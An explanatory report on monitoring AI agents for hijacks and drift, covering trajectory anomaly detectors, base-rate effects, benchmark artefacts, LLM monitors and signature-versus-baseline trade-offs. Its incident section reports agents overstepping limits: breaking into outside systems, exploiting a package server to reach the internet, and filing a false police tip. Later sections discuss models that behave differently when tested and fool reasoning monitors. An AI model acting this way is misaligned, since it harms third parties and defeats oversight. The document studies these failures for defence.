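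In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first tried averaging the embeddings of all steps in a trace and looking for unusual averages. The best F1 score was 0.69, because one odd step among ten moves the average only a tenth as far as the step itself deviates. The final detector reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs the original steps from these. It was trained on 5,752 good traces, so it reconstructs familiar sequences more accurately than strange ones. It was also trained to match traces to tasks, which helps it detect a sensible plan for the wrong task.

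Trajectory Guard scored an F1 of 0.88 and 0.94 on two sets of traces into which GPT-5 had inserted invalid steps. The inserted steps resemble an agent's own errors more than a hijack. Its recall was 86% on 3,802 attacked traces from a security benchmark and 92% on 184 logs of failures without an attacker. Neither of these sets contained normal traces, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. Each check takes 32 milliseconds, compared with more than 550 for a language model. Long traces are harder to compress, and F1 falls from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with more than ten.

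### Learning from labelled traces

Other detectors learn from both good and bad traces. Bad traces are scarce, so researchers usually make them. For *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took good traces, changed one step and had a language model continue from there. The changed step might be an error that involves no attacker, such as calling a tool with invalid arguments, starting a needless loop or carrying on after the task was finished.

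They made 31,742 such traces, paired each with its original, and trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to find the first wrong step. Training raised the model's F1 score from 70% to 82%, and the share of cases in which it correctly located and described the error from 6% to 54%. They then trained another version without any tasks from simulated physical environments and tested it on those tasks. Its F1 score of 83% was almost as high as with full training, but it located only 38% of errors instead of 53%. This is encouraging, but the same procedure had created the errors in every domain, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the procedure.

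The AgentDrift collection contains 12,536 synthetic traces, labelled for hijacks, from e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. The agent is hijacked in 5,536 traces, behaves ordinarily in 4,000 and resists an attack in 1,500. The other 1,500 are "hard negatives", which are legitimate but resemble attacks. For the support agent, a hard negative might be a customer who asks for a reply at a new address. Each step's label shows whether the step is normal, contains an instruction that the agent later obeys, serves the attacker or contains an instruction that the agent resists. In the hijacked traces, some agents serve the attacker until the end, some return to their task after one or two steps, and some obey only after a delay.

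DriftNet, which learned from these labels, reached an F1 score of 0.983 on tasks it had not seen. It found the step where the attack entered in 98.7% of hijacked traces. It flagged none of the 218 resisted attacks in the test and 2.9% of the hard negatives. If these figures held in practice, DriftNet would detect nearly all hijacked agents with few false alarms.

### What happens when attacks are rare

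Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of such detectors, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, TrajAD and DriftNet. In test sets with both normal and bad traces, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the traces. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six included no test on data from a second source. The eleven came from targeted searches and may not be complete, but they cover most of the approaches in use.

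To find out what these evaluations miss, Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real models with office, travel, banking and messaging tools. After removing very short runs, they had 2,294 hijacked and 392 normal AgentDojo traces. They set the alarm thresholds on training data, as an operator would have to.

Their combined detector is a logistic regression on tool counts and the ten features that name no tool. On AgentDrift it has an AUROC of 0.879, so it scores a random hijacked trace above a random normal one 88% of the time. That figure doesn't depend on how common hijacks are, but precision does. If $\pi$ is the base rate, then

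$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}.$$

At its threshold, the detector has a recall of 0.771 and a false positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of an operator's sessions are hijacked, 1,000 sessions would include 20 hijacked and 980 normal ones. The detector would raise about $20 \times 0.771 \approx 15$ true alerts and $980 \times 0.192 \approx 188$ false ones. Its precision would be 7.6%, so an analyst would read about 12 false alerts for each true one, and the detector would still miss about five hijacks. On the test set, where half of the traces are hijacked, its precision at the same threshold is 80%.

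For half of the alerts to be true at a 2% base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to 1.6%. A detector that also learned the order of calls came closer, with an AUROC of 0.936, and would raise about 14 true and 44 false alerts per 1,000 sessions.

Precision also depends on the mix of normal sessions. The combined detector flagged 12% of ordinary traces but 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% base rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all normal sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator whose customers often make unusual but legitimate requests should therefore expect more false alerts than a benchmark suggests.

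The same conversion makes other published results easier to judge. TraceAegis had 97% precision and 96% recall on the hospital agent, in a test where about half of the traces were abnormal. That implies a false positive rate of about 3.3%. At a base rate of 2%, its precision would be about 37%, which is still usable if someone has time to read 50 alerts per 1,000 sessions.

An operator can use a detector with poor precision to find drift that affects many sessions, by watching the share of sessions it flags. The combined detector would flag 19.2% of sessions if none were bad. If a new model made a fifth of sessions look like hijacks, and the detector caught them at the rate it catches hijacks, that share would rise by about 12 percentage points. With 1,000 sessions the standard error is only 1.2 points, so the change would be obvious. Hijacks in 2% of sessions would raise the share by 1.2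 points, which could easily be chance, so finding rare hijacks requires a detector that is accurate on individual sessions.

### Familiar tasks and new tools

A detector can also do well on a benchmark because it has seen the same tasks during training. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) showed this with a detector called MCPShield on a benchmark of 80 tasks. One version used only each call's tool name, a numerical code for its arguments and the length of the result. Its AUROC was 0.898 when Zavrak split the traces at random between training and testing, but fell to 0.640 when no task appeared in both sets. The detector had learned which tasks usually came with attacks, and it could recognise those tasks because different tasks use different tools.

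The score fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891, for a version that used embeddings of the arguments and results. Even 0.891 may be too high, because all the attacked traces came from one model while the normal ones came from eight, and Zavrak warns that the detector could partly be recognising that model's style.

Splitting the training and test data by task is not always enough. On AgentDrift, it made no clear difference because tasks in the same domain share tools. But an operator's agent will sometimes get new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measure this by tool coverage, the share of calls in the test data that go to tools in the detector's training data. For example, if a developer replaces the support agent's record reader with two new tools, and a normal ticket then takes six calls, four of them to familiar tools, coverage falls from 100% to 67%.

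Abbasi and colleagues simulated new tools by hiding a growing share of tool names from detectors they had already trained. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest shares.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positive rate, all known | False positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features that name no tool | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.284 | 0.284 |
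| Combined with tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.192 | 0.657 |
| Order of calls | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Order of calls, with dropout | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.05–0.07 | 0.05–0.07 |

Without dropout, the best and worst detectors swapped places. The rankings crossed when between 48% and 78% of calls went to known tools. A company that chose its detector using a benchmark with familiar tools could therefore have the wrong one soon after a large update.

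The combined detector shows how this happens. It scores a trace by adding a part for the tool counts $a$, a part for the other features $b$ and a constant:

$$g = w_a \cdot a + w_b \cdot b + c.$$

If every tool is new, all the counts are zero, so the first part is the same for every trace and can't help rank them. The ranking then depends only on the weights $w_b$, which training fitted to work alongside the tool counts and which rank traces less well alone. The first part also shifts all the scores in the same direction. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain with all its tools, this shift multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by 5 to 7, so far more normal traces crossed the threshold.

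The detector that reads the order of calls uses a special symbol for unknown tools. Every tool in the training data was known, so training never gave that symbol a useful meaning. The effect was similar but larger.

Dropout fixes this by hiding some tool names during training. The detector still doesn't learn what a new tool does, but it stops treating novelty as a sign of attack. For the detector that reads the order of calls, Abbasi and colleagues replaced each name with the unknown symbol 20% of the time. The false positive rate then stayed nearly constant as tools disappeared, and accuracy with known tools did not fall. For the combined detector, they added a copy of the training data with all tool counts set to zero. The combined detector then ranked traces in new domains almost exactly as the detector without tool counts did.

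The researchers also rebuilt DriftNet's design, which reads embedded steps and so can represent a new tool without a special symbol. It still ranked traces well in new domains, but its threshold worked less well there. Its false positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11% in three domains, and its recall fell to 35% and 62% in the other two. An operator who adds a new kind of work should therefore check the threshold on some traces from that work.

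AgentDrift is an extreme case because its domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out groups of tasks in AgentDojo, the combined detector did not consistently perform worse than the one without tool counts.

### From one benchmark to another

The largest failure came when they trained detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. The table gives the AUROC for each combination.

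| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features that name no tool | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined with tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Order of calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedded steps | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words in the full text | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector's performance fell to chance on the new benchmark, AgentDojo. Most of the same designs did well when trained on it, so the benchmark's difficulty alone does not explain the failure.

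New tools explain part of the failure, as only 7.5% of calls in AgentDojo went to tools that appear in AgentDrift. But the detector that uses only words failed too, and its results suggest that writing style is a more basic cause. Each kind of trace in AgentDrift has its own style, which comes from the prompts that produced it. The token "2026" appears in 74% of the ordinary training traces and only 5% of the hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked traces and in no normal ones. A detector can score almost perfectly on either benchmark by learning how the benchmark's makers wrote the data.

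The AgentDojo phrases also appear in 95% of the traces where the attack failed, so a detector that relies on them recognises attempted hijacks rather than changes in the agent's behaviour. More generally, cues that an attacker can influence are unreliable, even if they work well on a benchmark.

The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, tasks and definitions of a successful hijack, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the drop in performance. It also tested only a reconstruction of DriftNet, on one pair of benchmarks and in one direction. Still, DriftNet's published score is now weak evidence of how it would perform on another company's agent.

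### A monitor that needs no training

A language model can judge an agent's actions without learning from either benchmark. AlignmentCheck, part of a security toolkit from Meta, gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, then prompts it to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user did not set. AlignmentCheck leaves out tool outputs, so the model never reads the attacker's text.

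Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with an open Llama model and with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDojo, the two versions scored AUROCs of 0.930 and 0.934, respectively, far above the detectors trained on AgentDrift. This is probably because the monitor's question is close to the definition of a hijack, though the experiment doesn't prove this. The scores may be somewhat inflated because Meta had used AgentDojo to evaluate the prompt. The monitor depends on informative tool names. When the researchers hid them on AgentDrift, the Llama version's AUROC fell from 0.856 to 0.765.

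AlignmentCheck still raises too many false alerts. Its own decision rule flags a session if any step looks wrong. With Llama, the rule caught 90% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions but also flagged 17.3% of normal ones. At a 2% base rate, 1,000 sessions would give 18 true and about 170 false alerts, a precision of 9.6%. With Claude, it flagged only 3.8% of normal sessions, which would give about 18 true and 37 false alerts. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31% of normal sessions, and its precision would be 5.4%.

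The Claude version of the monitor flagged 6% of the attacks that the agent resisted and the Llama version flagged 21%, compared with 31% for the word-based detector trained on AgentDojo. The monitor is therefore a more direct test of whether an agent's behaviour has changed.

### Detection before the next step

The tests by Abbasi and colleagues and by Zavrak used finished sessions. By the end of a session, the support agent would already have sent the customers' records to the attacker. To prevent this, a detector has to judge an incomplete trace before the agent takes its next step.

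A natural time to check is when a tool returns its result. *AgentTether* (2026) checks before passing the result to the agent, and uses a moving average of recent scores so that one exploratory step does not trigger an intervention. TrajAD checks the trace at regular intervals. If it finds an error, it stops the agent before the next step and identifies the step to return to. It correctly identified the error in only 54% of cases, so the agent would often return to the wrong step. Frequent checks also make a false alarm more likely in each session, as repeated tests on an endpoint do.

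Looking at each step on its own is not enough. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, studied agents that leave their task through a series of reasonable-looking actions. Nine measures of individual steps, such as how uncertain a model was about them, reached an AUROC of at most 0.73. Their own monitor keeps track of whether the whole run still matches what the user authorised. After every step, a language model fills in a structured description, and fixed rules turn it into three deviations between 0 and 1:

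- Role: is the agent doing things outside its permitted scope?
- Goal: is it pursuing something other than the user's objective?
- Evidence: is it relying on claims that the task and its observations do not support?

When an agent handles a report of a lost parcel, reading a neighbour's record "to compare deliveries" would raise the role deviation, and opening an investigation into the courier would raise the goal deviation.

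The monitor takes a weighted average of the three deviations and adds a penalty if all of them exceed 0.4. The penalty is a quarter of

$$\phi = \left(\frac{r-0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{g-0.4}{0.6} \times \frac{e-0.4}{0.6}\right)^{1/3}.$$

If all three are 0.6, the average is 0.6, $\phi$ is 0.33 and the total is 0.68. If one of them drops to 0.4, the penalty disappears. The penalty helps the monitor detect a run that is moderately wrong in every respect. A running total that gives older steps less weight detects small deviations that persist.

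He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 traces of desktop work, financial analysis and medical database queries. With GPT-4o or a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, it detected departures from the task with an F1 score above 93% in all three areas, and it raised false alerts on at most 4.2% of normal runs. At a 4.2% false positive rate, if 2% of sessions depart from the task, 1,000 sessions would produce about 41 false alerts and at most 20 true ones. The test included only 80 normal traces, so the real rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

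The monitor was much worse at detecting when an agent kept doing plausible work without making progress, or continued after it had finished. The median F1 score for these cases was 18% across models and areas, but GPT-4o reached 98% on desktop tasks, where a file or setting usually shows that the work is done. In financial and medical research, careful checking and pointless checking leave almost the same trace. A clear record of when each part of the task is complete might fix that, but better thresholds won't.

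The monitor detects a departure whether or not an attacker caused it. To tell a hijack from drift, an investigator can look at what the agent read just before its behaviour changed. If a tool result contained an instruction that the later steps carried out, a hijack is the obvious explanation. Finding no such instruction is weaker evidence of drift, because the attacker may have inserted one at an earlier step or through another channel.

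Simpler monitors can save work when agents fail without an attacker. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that places bets like those in the refusal example, using learned, readable rules such as "the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool reports an error". The monitor stops the run when the evidence passes a threshold.

In a test on programming tasks, stopping runs in this way saved 34% of tokens but also ended 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The share of completed runs with a correct answer rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, which implies that the monitor stopped about 30% of the runs that would have failed. Losing some successful runs to save tokens may be worthwhile when a failed run only wastes money, but not when a stopped run leaves a customer without an answer.

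Early detection also requires enough steps between the first error and the end of the run. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on healthy runs to predict each next step, then used CUSUM to add up its prediction errors. On an outside collection of 771 failed runs, the monitor caught 51% of failures with at least nine steps left after the first error, but only 7% of the failures were in this group. It caught none of the failures with three or fewer steps left, which made up 61% of the total.

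Dubey's monitor also needed training on each model's normal behaviour. After training on runs of a Qwen model, it had an AUROC of 0.527 on a Llama model doing the same tasks and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Training on the Llama model's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. Most of these tests used failures Dubey caused deliberately. On failures that arose naturally, the monitor ranked runs no better than chance unless Dubey recalibrated it.

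Dubey found a more reliable method for tasks with an answer that software can check. A short program recalculated the total in the agent's answer from the results its tools had returned. The program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. The support agent's operator could use a similar program to check, before each reply goes out, that any promised refund matches the order and that every record the agent read belongs to someone mentioned in the ticket.

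## Comparison with attack signatures and with waiting for failure

An operator can detect failures without a baseline. For example, a program can check a refund against the order, because whether the refund is correct doesn't depend on the agent's past behaviour. Outages, customers' complaints and regulators' letters also reveal failures. A second method is to search for the signatures of known attacks. The table compares these two methods with a baseline.

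| | Signature | Baseline | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can catch | Attacks and misbehaviour that someone has already described | Lasting changes in a recorded feature, harmful or not | Any harm that somebody notices |
| Delay | Almost none once an event matches | One observation for a large change, weeks for a small one | Minutes for an outage, months for a leak |
| False alarms | Few for an exact pattern, many for a loose one | Many, because most changes are harmless | Few, though some complaints are mistaken |
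| Cost | Little computing, but someone has to keep the patterns up to date | Recording, a warm-up period and staff to investigate alerts | Almost nothing until something fails, then the harm itself |
| What the investigator learns | Which known attack it probably is | Which features moved, but not why | That harm occurred, but often not how |

### Where signatures work best

Signatures suit attacks that look the same every time. If a support ticket contains a paragraph that hijacked another company's agent last week, a search for that paragraph can stop the ticket before the agent reads it. Honest customers are very unlikely to have written the same words. Whoever wrote the signature can also attach a note to the alert on what the attack does. Signatures work from the first day.

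Signatures also take little computing time. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, checking an event against 29 known patterns took about a microsecond, or 0.4 seconds a day at the study's 415,040 daily events, and the detector did not need to remember earlier events. But the most elaborate way of combining signals took only 11 microseconds per event, or under five seconds a day. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to prefer signatures, and it matters much less than the time staff spend on alerts.

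An exact pattern is easy to avoid, as with the renamed malware file. The fixed phrases in AgentDojo's hijacked traces would make an almost perfect signature on that benchmark, but an attacker could evade it by wording the instruction differently.

### Agents that misuse legitimate tools

Signatures have a deeper problem when agents do harm using tools they have permission to use, because the same actions can be legitimate. Bollinger and colleagues, writing for the non-profit Arcadia Impact, describe one version of this as "institutional compromise", in which an organisation legitimately deploys an agent that then optimises beyond its intended limits. Current systems can already do this. Their example is the AWS coding agent that deleted a production environment to fix a routine bug. Engineers sometimes have good reason to delete and rebuild an environment, so a signature for those commands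 would also match their work.

The report draws on interviews with 14 experts in fields including AI security, cybersecurity and open-source intelligence. They considered a system's output the most reliable behavioural sign of trouble. Besides over-thoroughness, they pointed to a mismatch between ability and goal, such as state-level hacking skills used for something trivial. They considered timing much less reliable. The report assigns low value to continuous activity at an inhuman pace, such as several days of uninterrupted code changes, because it is easy to mimic.

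Both of the favoured signs depend on the task. Forty searches are excessive for a lost parcel but may be right for a fraud investigation. A fixed pattern can't capture that difference, but a separate baseline for each task might. Bollinger and colleagues call anomaly detection the "practical synthesis" of what the experts told them, which is informed opinion rather than a measurement. Their report, published in June 2026, had no confirmed real-world loss of control to validate its framework against.

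### A measured comparison

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* provides measurements, but they concern attacks on computer infrastructure, not the behaviour of AI systems. It simulates a company with 200 people and 23 services and subjects it to 26 types of attack. Some attackers are insiders or services that abuse legitimate access, which is close to the problem of an agent misusing its tools.

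Attack signatures match one event at a time. Baselines describe what is normal for each person, device and service, and are used to flag unusual volumes and new combinations. Other methods combine signals from baselines and rules, giving less weight to signals that occur often.

| Method | Attacks found | False positives per day |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures, all alerts | 73% | 4,640 |
| Signatures, highest-scoring alerts only | 1% | Up to 100 |
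| Rules and baselines combined | 49% | Up to 10 |
| Tuned rules and baselines, combined across linked users and machines | 65% | Up to 1 |

If each false positive takes five minutes to dismiss, 4,640 of them take 387 hours, or a full working day for 48 analysts. This is surprising because signatures have a reputation for precision. The false positives probably arise because the simulated company's ordinary work includes incident repairs, nightly backups and other activity that resembles an attack. A signature for "someone used an emergency privilege" lacks the precision of a signature for one particular piece of malware.

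The successful methods also used rules, so the result does not clearly favour baselines. Detectors that raised an alert on each individual signal, including the baselines, found many attacks only when they also produced hundreds or thousands of false positives a day. The clearest evidence for baselines comes from attacks that copied out large volumes of data through a single system. These escaped detection until the study added a baseline for each user or service, each database table and each hour of the day, which caught 29 of 39 cases. This type of attack is also the closest match to the support agent's extra reads.

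There is discouraging evidence on whether baselines catch new attacks, which is supposed to be one of their advantages. A complete system that combined tuned rules and baselines with a language model that reviewed some alerts found 57% to 61% of attacks in its main tests, but only 17% when the attack types had not been used to tune it. Making the company ten times larger halved the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false positives a day. On 58 days of real login records with known attacks, the study's methods found attack activity within that limit only once.

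### What late discovery looks like

Several incidents in 2026 show how long harmful behaviour by AI agents can go unnoticed, even at the companies that build them.

| Incident | Began | Discovered or acted on | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | August | Anthropic scanned transcripts that its first review had missed |
| Three other Claude models attack real organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic reviewed old transcripts |
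| OpenAI's agents misuse an internal package server | 8 May | 4 July | The server failed |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July | July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 files a false homicide tip | 18 July | 28 September | Anthropic's internal review |

The false tip had the best-documented delay. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was supposed to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form as if it might know something about a case. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, told the police on 7 October and published its report on 9 October. The police had not noticed the tip because it was marked as spam in their records and nobody forwarded it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according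 to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists three other kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to get around limits on a web tool. The company says the real-world impact was minimal. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits both the number of cases and the number of transcripts reviewed. Without these figures, outsiders can't work out how common the behaviour was.

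The break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and took one day to find three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

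The first review missed the January break-in because it left out an entire batch of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found the batch in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* later described extending its monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

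The January transcript would also have been hard to judge from the model's reasoning alone. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model treated the attacked systems as part of the exercise in 87% of that reasoning and raised the possibility that they belonged to an unrelated third party in 1%.

A failure may reveal little about its cause at first, as OpenAI's case shows. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk by the company. On 8 May, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could write files to a server that stored software packages. Other agents began leaving one another messages there, and on 26 May they used the server to reach the internet. On 4 July their activity overloaded it. The outage revealed one route, which OpenAI closed by repairing the flaw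 that the agents had most recently exploited. OpenAI also deleted the messages. But these measures did not change the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's technical report describes how they later used a different unknown flaw in the same server to break into Hugging Face.

Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly-detection system in which a language model sorts through security data, and says that the correlation between several signals exposed the attack. This is the best real example of anomaly detection in these incidents, but the system monitored Hugging Face's own infrastructure and did not compare OpenAI's agents with their earlier behaviour.

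Nobody has shown that a baseline monitor would have caught any of these incidents earlier. Some features might have worked, such as the number of files that agents wrote to OpenAI's package server, which was presumably close to zero before May. Testing this one would require the server's logs and a count of how often it would have raised false alarms.

The companies did assess other kinds of monitor. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its own incidents, and that the system that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main incidents. These monitors look for kinds of behaviour that someone has described as dangerous, so they are closer to flexible signatures than to baselines. Anthropic developed some of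 them after the incidents, which makes it easier for them to catch that behaviour.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated and that nobody was being harmed. Before publishing the package, the model had tried to get a phone number, and money to pay for one, just to open an e-mail account. This looks like the mismatch between effort and goal that Bollinger's experts described, though spotting it afterwards is much easier than setting a threshold for it in advance.

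### Two changes that standard tests missed

In April 2025, the update that made GPT-4o flatter people did well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with some of its users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured flattery. Users noticed quickly because the fault appeared in ordinary conversations with a very large number of people, which makes this a best case for waiting for failure. The false tip, by contrast, went to only one recipient and was marked as spam in that recipient's records.

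OpenAI already knew the model had changed, so a description of how its answers had changed would have been more useful than an alarm, provided someone took it seriously.

Anthropic's infrastructure faults later that year make a better case for using a baseline, because nobody intended to change anything. The company's evaluations did not show the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the final answer right. Comparing the answers themselves might have detected the faults sooner, but only with a large sample, because the faults affected a minority of requests.

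### Faults that are already in the baseline

A baseline records usual behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is right. If the support agent had been reading six records per ticket since its first day, its behaviour in June would match its behaviour in April, and the baseline would show no deviation.

A fault doesn't even have to be present all the time. Suppose that during the spring the agent read about six records per ticket on one day in ten, and three on the other days. The average rises from 3.0 to 3.3. The variance is the ordinary 0.09 plus the variance between the two kinds of day:

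$$\sigma^2 = 0.3^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (6-3)^2 = 0.90.$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.95, and a June day at 6.0 is $(6.0 - 3.3)/0.95 = 2.8$ standard deviations above normal instead of 10. An alarm set at 3 standard deviations now does not go off, even if the agent reads six records every day in June.

Using the median instead of the average, and measuring the spread from typical days, would solve this example, but this method fails once the fault is present on about half of the days. Averaging over several days or using CUSUM would also help the operator notice that six reads have become more frequent, but not that the first occurrences were already a problem.

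Anthropic's cybersecurity tests contained a fault of this kind. The test environments were mistakenly set up with internet access from the start, so a baseline recorded from earlier runs in them would probably have included outside connections as normal. A fixed rule against internet connections would have been a better check, because it is based on what the operator intended rather than on what usually happened.

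### A single rare act

Divergence is a lasting change, so a monitor that looks for it may miss a single event. The support agent handles 500 tickets a day. If it reads 50 extra records on one of them, the daily average rises by 0.1 records per ticket, a third of a standard deviation. A detector that scores each ticket separately would easily detect the extra reads. But it would miss a harmful message on a ticket where the agent normally sends one message, because the message count would be normal.

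The false homicide tip was even harder to distinguish from normal behaviour. The model was supposed to do tasks on random web pages, so filling in a form would not have been unusual. Some baselines flag the first visit to a website, but in this test nearly every website would have been new. A rule against submitting forms to government addresses might not have worked either, because the police site's address, PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, doesn't look like a government address. The form was harmful because of what it said, which counting clicks or submissions would not reveal.

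### A model that behaves differently when tested

Monitoring a model with fixed prompts relies on the assumption that its answers represent how it treats its users. In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) compares violations of this assumption with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory tests and reduced a car's emissions during them, but emissions on the road were much higher. Regulators call such software a defeat device.

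Ferrara's definition for AI has three conditions. Some property of the input separates tests from ordinary use. The system's behaviour depends on that property, and neither the system nor its operator discloses this. Finally, the system does better in the test by the test's own criterion. If $\varphi$ is the score, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{test}}[\varphi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{use}}[\varphi] \ge \Delta > 0.$$

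The definition excludes filters that refuse dangerous requests, because they do so openly. It also excludes models that simply do worse on unfamiliar inputs. Models that deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities fit less neatly, because they score lower in the test. Ferrara includes them by treating approval for release as the criterion, which makes the definition rather flexible.

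The difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use can come from a company or from training. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama-4 Maverick to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, and released a different version to the public. A baseline recorded from the leaderboard's answers would have described the wrong system. Models can also recognise tests without being told. Ferrara cites a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.83, though this result does not show that the model behaved differently in evaluations.

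To see what this does to a monitor, suppose a model recognises a share $q$ of the monitor's prompts. If its behaviour changes by $\Delta_1$ on recognised prompts and $\Delta_0$ on all others, the monitor measures

$$q\,\Delta_1 + (1-q)\,\Delta_0.$$

If refusals of dangerous requests fall by 20 percentage points in ordinary use but not at all on prompts the model recognises as tests, and the model recognises 90% of the monitor's prompts, the monitor measures a fall of 2 points. It needs about 100 times as many answers to detect this as it would to detect a 20-point fall. If the model recognises every prompt, the monitor cannot detect the fall, however many answers it collects.

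An independent study exposed Volkswagen's cheating by measuring the cars' emissions on real roads. The equivalent for an AI system is to build a second baseline from live traffic and compare the two on similar requests. This can reveal a difference that has existed since the first day, which neither baseline would show alone. To find out what the model reacts to, Ferrara proposes varying one possible trigger at a time, such as the format of the question or the user's apparent identity, and checking whether behaviour changes sharply.

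Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. After its incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that no model could solve within the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. In a separate simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, those newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the results may overstate what they would do on the real internet.

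### The case for waiting for failure

A failure confirms a problem that a deviation can only suggest. If a customer's data appears on a public website, nobody needs to ask whether the agent's extra reads were harmless. Operators can also use confirmed failures to measure the recall and precision of any other detector. An operator who waits for failure also doesn't have to guess in advance which features will matter.

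For small and visible faults, waiting may be the sensible choice. A baseline saves money roughly when

$$\lambda \times R \times d \times h > F \times c,$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of faults per year, $R$ the recall, $d$ the number of days by which the baseline speeds up discovery, $h$ the harm per day, $F$ the number of false alerts per year and $c$ the cost of investigating each one. Suppose a company expects one fault every two years, and its monitor catches 60% of them. If the fault is a hidden leak that costs $500 a day and would otherwise stay hidden for 60 more days, the monitor saves $9,000 a year on average. One false alert a week at $100 each costs $5,200, so the monitor is worth having. If the fault is a badly worded reply that customers would report the next day, the saving is $150 a year. This ignores the cost of recording and of false reassurance, and nobody knows $\lambda$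 or $R$ very precisely for an AI agent.

Waiting for failure works better when failures are easy to report. Bollinger and colleagues rate 12 observable signs of trouble and judge user-reported conversations both highly feasible to collect and highly valuable. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has used publicly shared conversations to document hundreds of incidents.

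The case for waiting for failure is much weaker when the harm is severe, irreversible or hard to see. The organisations that Claude broke into hadn't noticed, so waiting for their complaints would not have worked. Bollinger and colleagues add that people review an agent's work less carefully as the agent proves useful. An agent that has been reliable for a year may therefore have more time to do damage before anyone notices.

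### Combining the three

The three methods have different blind spots, which is the main reason to combine them. If a signature detector caught 30% of bad cases, a baseline 40% and failure reports 50%, and their misses were independent, together they would catch

$$1 - 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 79\%.$$

The true figure would be lower because real misses are not independent. A subtle act is likely to escape all three methods, as the false tip apparently did for more than two months. If each method sends its own alerts to the staff, the false alarms also add up.

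*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* tests one way to limit them. Each signal starts with a score $s$ for how suspicious it is, which the system reduces according to the number of times $f$ that its rule fires per day:

$$w = \frac{s}{1 + f/10}.$$

Signals about the same user or machine then raise its risk $r$ from the old value to $1 - (1-r)(1-w)$.

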